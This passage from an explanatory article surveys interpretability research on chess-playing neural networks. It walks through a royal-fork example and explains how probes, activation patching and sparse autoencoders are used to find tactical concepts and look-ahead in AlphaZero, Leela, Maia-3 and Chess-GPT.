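# Interpreting Chess-Playing Neural Networks: Forks, Other Tactics and Look-Ahead

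## Chess tactics, chess networks and the tools for looking inside them

Mechanistic interpretability studies what a neural network's internal quantities represent and how they combine to produce an output. The field exists because engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, which researchers have to work out after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what these models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

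Researchers often use chess-playing networks to work on that gap. These networks take in a position and output a move or a score for each possible move. The best play at grandmaster strength or above but are far smaller than large language models, and chess has a centuries-old vocabulary of named patterns that researchers can look for. Researchers mainly ask how a network represents a tactic, such as a fork or a pin, and whether it works out future moves within a single pass (one trip from input to output) or relies on pattern recognition.

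### A royal fork, worked through

Here is a position with White to move. Capitals are White's pieces, small letters Black's.

```
8  q . . . k . . .
7  . . . . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . N . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . P P P
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

In FEN, the standard one-line notation for positions, this is `q3k3/5ppp/8/3N4/8/8/5PPP/6K1 w - - 0 1`.

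White's knight (N) stands on d5. A knight moves in an L, two squares one way and one square to the side, and jumps over anything in between, so this one can reach c7. From c7 it attacks e8, where Black's king stands. That is check, an attack on the king, and the rules oblige Black to deal with it at once. From c7 the knight also attacks a8, the queen's square. A single move that attacks two or more enemy pieces is a fork; when the targets are king and queen, it is a royal fork. (This one is a knight fork too, since a knight makes it.)

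Black must move the king, because no black piece can capture on c7 and nothing can block a knight's check. White then takes the queen. Players write this line as Nc7+, a king move, Nxa8, where + means check and x means capture. Black can still trap the knight in the corner by playing Kd7 and then Kc6, but that wins back only a knight for the queen.

The fork works because it gives check, a forcing move that leaves the opponent few acceptable replies. Two other knight moves each make only one of the two threats, and both fail. Nb6 attacks the queen without giving check, so Black has a free turn to play Qa1, which is checkmate. Nf6+ gives check without attacking the queen, and Black's g-pawn takes the knight. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, uses the same kind of comparison as an experiment, editing real positions so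 that only the check or only the attack on the queen is left.

If White's king moves from g1 to f3, Black's queen on a8 pins the knight on d5 to the king along the long diagonal. A pinned piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. Here that piece is the king, so the pin is absolute and Nc7+ is illegal, even though a knight on c7 would still attack the same pieces as before.

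### Shape or calculation

A player can find Nc7+ in two ways. One is to notice that the knight can reach a square a knight's move from both the king and the queen, and to move it there without considering what happens next. The other is to calculate that after Nc7+, the king moves and Nxa8 wins the queen for White, a line of three moves if each player's turn counts as one. Both methods give the same answer in this position, so the fact that a network plays Nc7+ is no evidence for either.

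Other positions distinguish such a rule from calculation, at least for a while. With a black bishop on d6, the pattern is still there, but the bishop takes the knight on c7. The rule is easily repaired by adding "and no enemy piece covers the landing square", which is still a rule about the current position. If a black rook on d8 replaces the bishop, the landing square is safe and the knight still attacks king and queen, but after Nc7+ Ke7, Nxa8 Black plays Rd1, checkmate. The rule then needs another clause. A network with enough such clauses would look a lot like one that calculates from the outside, so people who want to tell the difference end up looking inside the network.

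In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ask whether networks learn algorithms such as look-ahead or vast collections of heuristics, such as playing knight forks because of their geometric pattern. They take the second possibility seriously. Earlier work on networks with this general architecture found that they tend to add up the results of many shallow computations and improve their predictions a little at each layer, which is roughly how a collection of heuristics would behave.

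Look-ahead here means using information about specific future moves to choose the current one. Search also requires generating and comparing several lines of play by a general procedure. A network is looking ahead if it represents the later move Nxa8 and uses that information to choose Nc7+, but it isn't searching unless it also compares that line with another. A network may look ahead in some positions but not others. Human players judge many quiet positions at a glance and calculate when the tactics get sharp, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that their network looks ahead in every position.

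### Five networks

In chess programming, "search" can also mean a program outside the network that explores possible continuations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a Monte Carlo tree search. The search simulates continuations from the current position, using the network at each step to suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, then picks the move that the simulations favoured. In training, AlphaZero played itself with 800 simulations per move, and the network learned to predict, in a single pass, both the search's choices and the final result. This is a reason to suspect that the network itself looks ahead, though good enough heuristics would also lower the training error.

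Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. The name covers a series of networks, and the recent ones are transformers. The other three networks play without a search program. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained a 270-million-parameter model to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts what a human of a given rating would play. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) introduced Chess-GPT, a small language model trained only on chess games.

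| Network | Input | Training goal | Play | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Grids of pieces, for the current position and seven earlier ones | Match the search's move choices and predict the result, from self-play | Superhuman with search | Yes |
| Leela Chess Zero | The contents of 64 squares, now and in recent positions | As AlphaZero | Superhuman with search | Yes |
| Searchless model of Ruoss and colleagues | The position as a string of 77 symbols, plus one candidate move | Predict Stockfish's winning chances after that move | Grandmaster level in fast games against people | None |
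| Maia-3 | The contents of 64 squares, now and in seven earlier positions, plus both players' ratings | Predict the move a human played | Human-like, at a chosen rating | None |
| Chess-GPT | The game so far as text, one character at a time | Predict the next character | Modest; its larger version won 64% of games against Stockfish's weakest setting | None |

The search program adds a lot of playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with and without it, and rated their strength in Elo points. AlphaZero's network scored 1777 on its own and 2470 with 400 simulations per move. For Leela the figures were 2292 and 2858. Interpretability researchers study the network without the search program, so any planning they find must happen inside the network's forward pass. The bare networks have kept improving. In a similar tournament, Monroe and colleagues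 rated a newer Leela network of 191 million parameters at 2374 on its first-choice moves alone. With the search program, the same design has beaten Stockfish in several computer chess events.

(There is some confusion about the Leela network in the Ruoss tournament, T82. Ruoss and colleagues list it as convolutional, and noted that its exact architecture was unpublished at the time. Jenner and colleagues, who took it apart, describe a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters.)

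### From squares to a move

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaZero's network as a stack of 20 convolutional blocks. Each convolution combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop at one end of a diagonal takes several layers to reach the other. The remaining networks are transformers, in which any part of the input can influence any other in a single step.

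A transformer works on a list of tokens. In a language model these are words or fragments of words. In Leela and Maia-3 they are the 64 squares of the board, so each square has its own vector from the first layer to the last. This is a large part of why researchers like these two networks. Every layer adds its output to these vectors, which are called the residual stream. In T82 the residual stream holds 768 numbers per square. Chess-GPT also has a residual stream, but its tokens are the characters of a game record, so no single token corresponds to a particular square.

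Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between squares. In the standard form that Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, set out for a 64-square network, every square i gets three vectors computed from its current state: a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). The head scores each pair of squares by

e(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors. It turns the scores for each square i into weights α(i, j) that add up to 1, and then gives square i the weighted sum Σ α(i, j) v(j) over all squares j. (Maia-3 adds a learned geometric bias to the scores, computed from the whole position.) One head therefore has a 64 × 64 grid of weights, and anyone can draw a row of it on a chessboard and look.

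Monroe and Chalmers found that most attention heads in their largest model follow the movement of some piece, with high weights on squares a knight's move away, for example, or along a bishop's diagonals. These patterns persist even when no such piece is left on the board. One head in the first layer always puts its weight on the opponent's queen. So the information needed to recognise a fork by its shape is easy to find in networks of this kind.

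The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network) comes after attention and processes each square's vector separately, using only the information already there. For the vector at c7 to reflect a queen on a8, an attention head has to move that information to c7, directly or through another square.

At the end of the network sits the policy head, which produces the policy, the probability distribution over moves. In Leela and Maia-3 it follows the form of a chess move, from one square to another. The head computes a "start" vector s and a "destination" vector t for every square, and scores a move by multiplying them:

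logit(d5 → c7) = s(d5) · t(c7).

Maia-3 also divides by a constant. A logit is a move's raw score before it is converted to a probability. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of start and end squares. Pawn promotions need extra entries because the same two squares can mean a new queen or a new knight, which brings the total in Maia-3 to 4,352. The Leela program then sets the logits of illegal moves to minus infinity and normalises the rest.

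Under this formula, the score of Nc7+ depends only on the final vectors at d5 and c7. The move forks the king on e8 and the queen on a8, but the policy head doesn't use the vectors at those two squares. Any information about the king and queen that affects the score must therefore have reached d5 or c7 by the last layer. Much of the later work relies on this constraint, and researchers can try to detect the information in earlier layers as it moves to those squares.

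The other networks are harder to study in this way. AlphaZero's head scores each combination of a starting square and one of 73 types of movement. The searchless model takes a candidate move as part of its input and estimates the winning chances, repeating this for every legal move, so it has no head for moves. Chess-GPT writes its move one character at a time.

### Reading information out: probes and the logit lens

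A probe is a small, separate model trained to detect a concept, such as an available fork, from a network's activations (its internal numbers). To train one, researchers collect positions with and without a fork, run them through the network, save the activations at some layer, and fit the probe to tell the two groups apart. McGrath and colleagues, whose list of concepts includes forks and pins, used about the simplest kind of probe. It predicts the presence of a concept as σ(w · z + b), where z is the vector of activations, w and b are learned, and σ squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on positions it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

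The information must be easily readable because the board itself already determines whether a fork exists, so a powerful enough probe could work out the answer from the raw input and credit the network with it. Layers don't add information in the strict sense, but they can make it easier to extract. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare their scores with a baseline. Karvonen's probes on Chess-GPT name the contents of a square correctly 99.6% of the time, while the same probes on an untrained network with random weights manage about 75%, partly because most squares are empty for most of a game. The gap between the two scores measures what training contributed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, describes a further check in which researchers scramble the labels and train the probe again. If the probe learns the scrambled labels too, it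 is memorising its training data, and its score on the real ones deserves little trust.

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information, because the probe is trained afterwards on a frozen copy of the network. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered properties that didn't help at all with the original model's task. McGrath and colleagues also caution that, in their own results, a probe may have detected something that merely accompanies the concept. This is hard to rule out because chess concepts are badly entangled. For example, if a queen is under attack and in an absolute pin, moving it out of danger would leave the king in check, so the move would change more than whether the queen can be captured.

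The logit lens needs no training. It applies the network's own policy head to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, to show which moves already score highly. Run on the position above, it would show the layer at which Nc7+ begins to outscore the other moves. The lens detects only what the policy head is built to read, a limit that Litman states for Maia-3. A vector on a8 might encode "about to lose the queen to a fork" at layer 3 without affecting the lens's score for Nc7+, because the policy head computes that score from the vectors on d5 and c7. A low score at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the network hasn't detected the fork yet.

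### Intervening: ablation and activation patching

Researchers use ablation to test whether a component matters. They remove its output, usually by subtracting it or setting it to zero, and measure how the network's answer changes. Litman, for example, removes one attention head at a time and records the change in the logit of the move in question. The logit is a better measure here than the probability, which also changes whenever another move's logit changes.

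If ablating a head lowers the logit of Nc7+, the network was relying on that head in this position, but the drop alone doesn't show what the head does. It might detect forks, encode knight geometry that every knight move needs, or supply something so general that removing it hurts all moves alike. Controls help separate these possibilities. Jenner and colleagues repeat their ablations on randomly chosen squares to check whether the same kind of damage does as much harm there. For a supposed fork head, the natural control is a knight move that forks nothing. If ablating the head lowers that move's logit just as much, "fork head" is the wrong label, even if the effect on forks is large.

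Activation patching is a more delicate intervention that uses two inputs differing in one important detail. For example, the clean input could be the position above, and the corrupted input the same position with Black's queen on a4 instead of a8, so that Nc7+ still gives check but attacks no queen. The researcher runs the network on the clean position, replaces the activation at one square in one layer with the one from the corrupted run, and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. If the score of Nc7+ falls sharply, the replaced activation carried information about the queen's location that the network needed for its answer. Repeating this for every square and layer maps where that information is stored and at which layers it moves.

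The map that patching produces depends on the choice of corruption. If the two positions differ in many ways, much of the network will appear to matter. Jenner and colleagues therefore use a weaker network to filter the corruptions. They keep only changes that spoil the best move according to the strong network but barely affect the weak network's output. They hope this isolates whatever the strong network does beyond shallow pattern matching. Even then, patching only locates the information that matters and doesn't reveal the algorithm that uses it.

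A variant shifts an activation along a chosen direction instead of replacing it, which can turn a probe into a causal test. Karvonen took the direction that his probe had learned for "a pawn of mine is on c2", subtracted it from Chess-GPT's residual stream, and checked whether the model now played as if the pawn were gone. About 41% of the model's moves were legal on the board with the piece deleted when the edit wasn't applied, and the larger model reached 92% with the edit, so the model does use its internal board. The edit also blurred the model's record of other pawns.

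### Learned dictionaries: sparse autoencoders and transcoders

With a probe, somebody has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder builds its own list. It takes an activation vector x and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b,

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each fᵢ says how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so that for any given input nearly all the fᵢ are zero. Researchers then pull up the positions on which a feature is most active, look for what these have in common, and give the feature a name. In a network with squares for tokens they can also see on which square it was active, and Monroe and colleagues report that some features make sense only once one knows the square.

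A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output vector from its input vector, using a few active features. It can therefore replace the MLP and show which features on the input side contribute to which outputs, while a sparse autoencoder only describes a state at one point. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder across two middle layers of an early version of Maia-3. It has 8,192 features and a reconstruction error of 1.6%, and they identify many of its features as tactical motifs, including forks and pins.

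These dictionaries have well-known defects, which Barez and colleagues discuss at length in their survey. Some features never activate, while others duplicate one another or split one concept between several entries. Training again from a different random start can produce a different dictionary. A transcoder also substitutes for part of the network, and whatever it fails to reproduce goes unexplained.

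Feature names call for the most caution, because researchers usually base them on the few positions where a feature is most active. A feature whose top twenty positions are all royal forks may also be active, more weakly, on thousands of boards where a knight just stands near a king. To check, researchers have to look at the weaker activations too, then change the feature and see whether the network stops playing the fork.

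## AlphaZero: probing for human chess concepts

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, so any concept like "my queen is under attack" in its network can't have come from people. McGrath and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched for such concepts in a 2022 *PNAS* study. Research on human ideas inside chess networks largely starts with that study.

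### Labels, probes and plots

A probe needs thousands of labelled positions, and labelling them by hand would take too long, so McGrath and colleagues use programs. They define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. A function for the bishop pair, for example, returns 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise. Some of the functions come from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, which scores features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats separately. They wrote another 116 themselves.

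The positions come from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. After removing duplicates, the team used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and another 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so random guessing would be right half the time.

Training sets a probe's weights w to minimise

(probe's answer − label)² + λ|w|,

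averaged over the training positions. The second term penalises large weights and drives most of them to zero. Without some such restraint a probe could easily overfit, since AlphaZero's network holds 16,384 numbers per position in its last block.

McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every concept at each of the 20 blocks, and repeated this for snapshots of the network taken across a million training steps. They scored probes for yes-or-no concepts by accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1 (90% correct becomes 0.8). For numerical concepts they used r², the share of the label's variation that the probe accounts for.

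The results for one concept form a surface called a what–when–where plot. One axis is the training step, the other is depth in the network, and the height is the probe's score. Two edges serve as baselines. At depth zero the probe reads the raw input, and at step zero it reads a network with random weights. If the score is low along both edges and high elsewhere, training has made the concept easier to read. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere.

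In many of the plots, scores stay low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rise quickly with depth and level off at around block 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network does the computation relevant to these concepts in its first half, and that the later blocks either select a move or compute things not on their list.

### Forks, pins and threats

In their concept tables, McGrath and colleagues define forks by pawns, knights, bishops and rooks, as well as pins. They show how well AlphaZero's network encodes forks and most pins only in plots, without giving numbers in the text.

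The fork labels also differ slightly from what a player looks for, which is a move that creates a fork. They are positive only once the fork is on the board. In the royal fork from the previous section, the label would be negative with White's knight on d5 and positive once it reached c7. A probe could therefore get every label right without any information about whether a forking move is available.

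The text says more about other concepts:

| Concept | What the label measures | What the probes found |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish 8's overall evaluation | r² above 0.75 |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move | Accuracy rises all the way through the network |
| Threats | Stockfish 8's score for threats | The match improves during training, then worsens as AlphaZero gets stronger |
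| Material | Stockfish 8's score for the pieces on the board | After 100,000 steps, harder to read from the later layers |
| Imbalance | Stockfish 8's score for the mix of pieces | Readable in early layers but not in the last |

McGrath and colleagues also examined the worst 0.05% of the total-score probe's errors at block 10 of the fully trained network. Among these errors were 12 positions where the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all of them White could take Black's queen. They suggest that the difference comes from how the two programs search. Stockfish extends its search through a series of captures before it evaluates, so its evaluation function can ignore an imminent capture. AlphaZero's simulations may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the next capture into account. McGrath and colleagues describe this as a minimal form of look-ahead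 and interpret the mate-threat result similarly.

However, a rule about the current board, such as "a queen under attack is worth much less", would produce the same errors without representing the capture as a future move. A mate threat is harder to reduce to a short rule, but the current position still determines it, and a probe that detects it doesn't show how the network computed it. Neither result shows that the network uses a specific later move to choose its current one.

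DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's weights, so outside researchers can't rerun these probes on the original network. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) instead probed 12 training snapshots of a Leela network with nearly the same 20-block design as AlphaZero. They tested eight concepts, including mate threats and attacks on either queen, and used random labels as a control. The plots look very similar to AlphaZero's, but the study did not cover forks or pins.

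### Why a readable concept may go unused

Suppose that a fork always shifts the activations along two perpendicular directions, a and b, and that the later layers respond only to a. A probe that has learned b can detect every fork, but erasing b from the activations would not change the network's moves.

This could easily happen in AlphaZero. Each block adds its output to a running total, as a transformer's layers do, so by-products of earlier computations stay in the activations unless a later block cancels them. The penalty on the probe's weights doesn't help, because when several directions carry the same information, it favours a probe that uses few of them, regardless of whether the rest of the network uses those directions.

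Other kinds of network provide real examples. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe can accurately read the count from the tokens that cover the objects, but those tokens have no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the tokens do influence the answer, but probes can barely read the count from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks a language model's sparse-autoencoder features by how heavily a probe relies on them and, separately, by how strongly they affect the model's true-or-false answer. Many features that the probe relies on do not drive the answer.

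The vision result complicates reading a what–when–where plot, because the layer where a concept's score peaks may not be the layer where the network uses it. A low score is also ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

McGrath and colleagues also related concepts to the network's output by fitting a second model, which predicts AlphaZero's estimate of who is winning from concepts alone. After 128,000 steps of AlphaZero's training, a version of this model that uses only differences in piece counts gives each piece roughly the value that beginners learn. Material and space begin to matter at 2,000 steps, while king safety, mobility and threats contribute substantially only from about 32,000. Imbalance ends up with a weight near zero, and a probe finds it in the early layers but not in the last, so it is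 a good candidate for a concept that is readable but unused.

This still shows only a correlation. Having more pieces helps a player win, so any decent estimate of the winning chances will rise and fall with the piece count, however the network computes that estimate.

AlphaZero's play provides a separate check on the probing results. The team played training snapshots against each other, and the 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games. Kramnik, who reviewed games from these matches before seeing the other results, thought the weaker version lost material in exchanges because it had only a crude grasp of what the pieces were worth. The play therefore improved as expected at about the time the probes began to score well. This makes it more plausible that the network uses the concept of material, though many other things changed over the same 16,000 steps.

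Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, included this kind of check in their study of an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two edges of the board. For each of nine named patterns, they trained probes on 2,500 artificial boards and subtracted the score of a control probe given the same boards with the cells scrambled. They then built 100 boards per pattern to test play. For patterns that help their owner, they designed the boards so that the program would win if it played the pattern correctly and lose if it didn't. By the end of training, the program could use all of these patterns to win.

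Even so, Lovering and colleagues say they never checked whether failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board led to a mistake on that board. A program could also pass their tests by always blocking a chain that is about to win. To settle the matter, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the move changes, as Karvonen did when he deleted pawns from Chess-GPT's internal board. Nobody has published such a test for AlphaZero's forks, but researchers have since published one for pins in the searchless model.

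### Concepts that have no name yet

Besides using probes, McGrath and colleagues split activations into recurring components without labels, but they couldn't explain most of the components in the later layers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) investigated what else AlphaZero might represent and whether people could learn it.

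They started from AlphaZero's search. For a given position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it considers and rejects. If a single idea explains the preference, some direction in the activations should be stronger along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. They therefore looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t,

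where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations along the chosen and rejected lines. (A vector of zeros satisfies this as written, so a working version needs some margin.) For ideas that consist of avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. To reduce noise, they also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later.

The method started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, which steers it towards things the network learned late. Schut and colleagues focused on two layers near the output, where positions from AlphaZero's games span more dimensions than positions from grandmaster games (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer).

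Most of the resulting vectors were useless, and two filters removed them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. Schut and colleagues took positions that fit a concept, called prototypes, and found an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's first choice of move on fewer than 20% of them. They trained this "student" on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more when tested on random positions, so at least part of what they learned was better chess in general.

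The second filter tests for novelty. It tries to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions in human games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

A concept passed only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried. Another 27.1% failed, leaving fewer than 2% of the original vectors. "Novel" here means only that the network encodes something more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Because both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's own activations, the filter can't show that no human knows the idea.

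The study then tested four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each tried to solve puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players were not told which concept a puzzle belonged to.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
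|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black's pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3, apparently wasting a move. But the pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, so a few moves later White can sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop. White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

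Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems right. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. Eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. However those gains and losses are distributed, the standard error across concepts is above 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figure.

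The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. No grandmaster studied AlphaZero's lines from random positions, so the experiment can't distinguish learning a concept from learning that AlphaZero's answer is usually the strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. Puzzle difficulty also varied, and with four puzzles per concept in each round, one lucky guess raises the score by 25 percentage points.

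The design also does not show whether AlphaZero's network uses these vectors. They are more closely tied to its choices than an ordinary probe would be, because they separate lines that AlphaZero prefers from lines it rejects. But the teaching experiments test the positions that a vector selects, and those positions can be instructive even if the vector does not affect the network's decision.

### Does stronger play mean more human concepts?

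If good chess requires human chess concepts, stronger networks should contain more of them. AlphaZero's early training fits this idea, since most concepts become detectable by probes as the network improves.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues argue the opposite, that the searchless 270-million-parameter model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. They probed it for six strategic concepts: knight outposts, control of the centre, open files and diagonals, central pawn play, and pawn advances on each wing. They didn't test forks or pins. In the early layers, the probes were up to about 85% accurate. By layer 15, most had fallen to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is chance.

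Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that memorised openings don't help. Strong players annotated 240 positions, 40 per concept. The accuracy of probes trained on ordinary chess fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts, and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. The researchers summarise the drop as 10–20% and take it as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns, but the actual drops across their three types of probe and six concepts range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

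The probe itself could cause a drop of that size. A probe trained on ordinary positions may learn features that usually accompany an outpost, such as a typical pawn structure, and then fail when those features change, even if the network represents outposts equally well in both games. Training the probes on Chess960 alone doesn't resolve this, because 240 positions are very few for a model with 1,024 numbers per token.

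The decline with depth is harder to dismiss, but it has little to do with playing strength. Lomasov and colleagues studied one network, whose layers are stages in a single computation, so comparing layer 2 with layer 15 doesn't compare a weaker player with a stronger one. Layer 15 prepares an estimate of the winning chances after one candidate move. Once the earlier layers have taken an outpost into account, the later ones may not need to represent it separately.

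Comparing playing strength requires different networks or different stages of training, and McGrath and colleagues have the better evidence for this. Their concept scores generally rise during training, but later in training the match with Stockfish's threat score declines and material becomes harder to read from the later layers. So more strength doesn't reliably bring a closer match to these concepts. It's less clear that the network is moving away from human thinking. Stockfish 8's threat score is a hand-written formula, and a network that judges threats better than the formula will agree with it less, as might a grandmaster.

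AlphaZero's opening preferences developed differently from those of human players and varied between training runs. In the earliest recorded games, people overwhelmingly opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and over five centuries they broadened their choices. AlphaZero began by treating all first moves about equally, then narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues trained the system four times from different random starts and compared its replies in the Ruy Lopez, an opening where many experts consider two of Black's moves equally good. Two of the networks gave one move about 90% of the probability, and the other two strongly preferred the alternative.

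## Chess-GPT and Maia-3: what learned feature dictionaries recover

Unlike the AlphaZero probes, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require a list of concepts, but researchers then have to judge whether its features are any good, and in most domains they have no correct answers to check them against. For example, a language model feature that is most active on sentences about regret might track regret, apologies, or just the word "wish", and no simple rule can determine which sentences express regret.

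Chess has such rules, because the position alone determines whether there is a knight on f3 or an absolute pin. Researchers can label as many positions as they like with almost no effort and compare every feature with every label, at weak activations as well as strong ones.

### Chess-GPT's internal board

Chess-GPT is a good first subject because its input contains no board. Karvonen trained it in two sizes, with 8 and 16 layers, on the text of 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The text of a game begins like "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 …". "Nf3" gives the square a knight moves to but not the one it left, so it's hard to continue a game legally without some record of where the pieces are. The smaller model makes legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. They aren't just repeating games from the training data, since every game in a sample of 100 had departed from it by the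 tenth turn.

The idea came from Othello, a simpler board game. Earlier researchers had trained a similar model on lists of Othello moves and found that it had formed an internal board, but only when a program had generated the games at random. A model trained on about 130,000 human games gave poor results. Karvonen suspected that this was too little data and used 120 times as many human games for chess. The chess model also formed an internal board, which shows that random games aren't necessary.

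His best board probes classify 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger model and 99.1% in the smaller one. Since a board has 64 squares, that is about one wrong square for every four boards in the larger model and more than one for every two boards in the smaller. One misplaced piece can create or destroy a fork, though some of these errors may come from the probes and not the network.

The activations also encode an estimate of the players' skill. A probe distinguishes games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen subtracted the average activation over 2,000 games by weak players from the average over 2,000 games by strong ones, and added the difference to the larger model's activations as it played. In games that began with 20 random moves, the model's win rate against Stockfish's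 weakest level rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, it rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%.

His explanation is that random opening moves look like weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. This complicates any study of tactics in Chess-GPT, because a missed fork could mean either that the network failed to represent the fork or that it predicted these players would miss it.

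Mei's 2025 workshop paper, *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, examines a GPT-2-style transformer trained on chess game records and proposes an algorithm for how it computes the board from a list of moves. Monroe and colleagues cite this work and Karvonen's as emerging evidence that such models reconstruct the board at every token. They see this as a weakness of using moves as tokens, because each token then represents the whole board instead of specialising in one part of it.

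### Scoring features against the rules

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used Chess-GPT to evaluate sparse autoencoders. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on the 8-layer model and the same number on an Othello model, using the residual stream after the sixth layer. The residual stream has 512 dimensions per token, and the dictionaries have 4,096 or 8,192 features.

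For chess, the answer key consists of 908 yes-or-no properties:

- 768 specify whether a particular kind of piece is on a particular square (12 kinds of piece times 64 squares).
- 128 specify whether the opponent threatens a particular square, or whether the player to move can legally move there.
- 12 describe the board as a whole. These include forks, pins, being in check, being able to give check and being able to capture the queen.

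The pin property covers only absolute pins. The fork property requires that the player whose turn it is already has a fork on the opponent's major pieces, which normally means queens and rooks. Taken literally, this rules out every royal fork, because the opponent must have dealt with any check on the previous turn. In the worked example, Black's king moves after Nc7+, so on White's next turn the knight attacks only the queen.

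To compare features with properties, Karvonen and colleagues first convert each feature into a yes-or-no signal. A feature counts as on when its activation exceeds a fraction t of its highest value in the data, and they try thresholds from 0 to 0.9. They then calculate an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses:

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (times the feature is on + times the property holds).

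Their first metric, coverage, measures how well the best single feature matches each property, and averages over the set of properties G:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_{i,t} F1(feature i at threshold t, property g).

Their other metric, board reconstruction, lets several features share the work. Using 1,000 games, the researchers identify the features that are right at least 95% of the time as signals of a given property. On 1,000 new games, they predict that the property holds whenever any of these features is on. They calculate F1 for each board across all the properties and average over the N boards:

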